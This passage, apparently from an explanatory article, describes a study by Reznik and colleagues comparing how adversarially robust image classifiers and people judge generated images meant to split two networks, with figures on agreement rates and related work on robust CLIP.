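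1. Choose two networks and give each a different target class, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other.
2. Have a generative model produce images from sets of 130 numbers.
3. Measure how confidently each network assigns its own target class to each image.
4. Adjust the numbers to raise both confidences, and repeat for up to 500 rounds.

The search uses only the networks' outputs, so gradient masking can't affect it. The generative model keeps the results looking like objects rather than noise. Reznik and colleagues made 1,008 images this way, covering all six pairs of networks and eight classes. Sixty people each judged 168 of them, choosing between the two target classes and stating how sure they were. Ten people judged each image.

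The table gives each network's accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 and its agreement with people on the images that targeted it, in per cent.

| Network | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2 | 51.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 49.7 | 48.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1 | 50.8 |
| Swin-L | 62.3 | 49.3 |

None of these agreement figures differs reliably from guessing. The majority answer of the other nine viewers predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the result can't be explained simply by confusing images. Even when all ten people agreed on an image, the networks matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. The result was similar when people said they were certain. On a measure that also takes confidence into account, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L matched people weakly, but the other two networks did not match them.

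However, the design guarantees an average of about 50%. The two target networks give opposite answers on each image, so every human choice agrees with exactly one of them. The four figures would average 50% even if every network judged images almost as people do. The useful finding is that none of the networks did better than the others. Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's probabilities, and that network agreed with them 85.5% to 87.9% of the time. None of the four networks came close to this with real participants.

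Results on images that targeted other networks are more informative, because the design does not fix their average. On these images, the four networks agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed 81.3% of the time on the same images. This 14-point gap is far larger than the measurement uncertainty.

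Even this comparison somewhat disadvantages the networks. The images exploit weaknesses of robust ImageNet classifiers, and the 17 other networks may share some of those weaknesses. Nobody searched for images on which people would disagree with each other, and Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that people may have individual weaknesses that are hard to find. The 67.3% figure also comes from images chosen to cause disagreement, so agreement on ordinary photographs is probably higher.

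Across the 17 networks, Reznik and colleagues found no link between agreement with people and robust accuracy, clean accuracy or network size. But with so few networks, a correlation would need to be about 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance. All 17 also came from near the top of the same ranking, which makes a link harder to detect. The study therefore gives no reason to expect that further progress against L-infinity attacks will bring networks closer to human judgement, but it can't rule out a moderate effect.

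### What robust networks share with people

Reznik and colleagues' experiment includes no ordinary networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training brings networks closer to people. Other evidence suggests that it does. Reznik and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte in which people saw images on which a robust network and an ordinary one disagreed, and tended to agree with the robust one. They also cite several experiments in which images designed to change a robust network's responses also changed the responses of people, or of cells in monkeys' visual cortex.

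Work on perceptual distances supports the same conclusion. Before any training on human judgements, robust versions of CLIP agreed with people more often than ordinary versions, typically by 3 to 7 percentage points on NIGHTS and BAPPS. Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses features that people can't see and leaves those that carry meaning. Training on NIGHTS judgements removed most of the advantage on NIGHTS, since both versions then agreed with people about 95% of the time.

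They also started from a grey image and changed it until the network's response matched its response to a chosen photograph. This produced a recognisable version of the photograph with robust CLIP, but noise with ordinary CLIP.

These findings are compatible with the disagreements on generated images. Adversarial training at 4/255 controls how a network responds to images close to its training photographs, where it seems to favour some of the features that people use. It does not directly control how the network responds to an image halfway between a lion and a race car, which is far from any photograph. Two networks can both be robust to small pixel changes and still place the boundary between those classes differently.

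Reznik and colleagues suggest trying classifiers that learn what images of each class look like, instead of only learning to tell the classes apart. Golan and colleagues found that, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, such classifiers predicted people's choices better than ordinary ones did. It is not yet known whether they would also do so on ImageNet.
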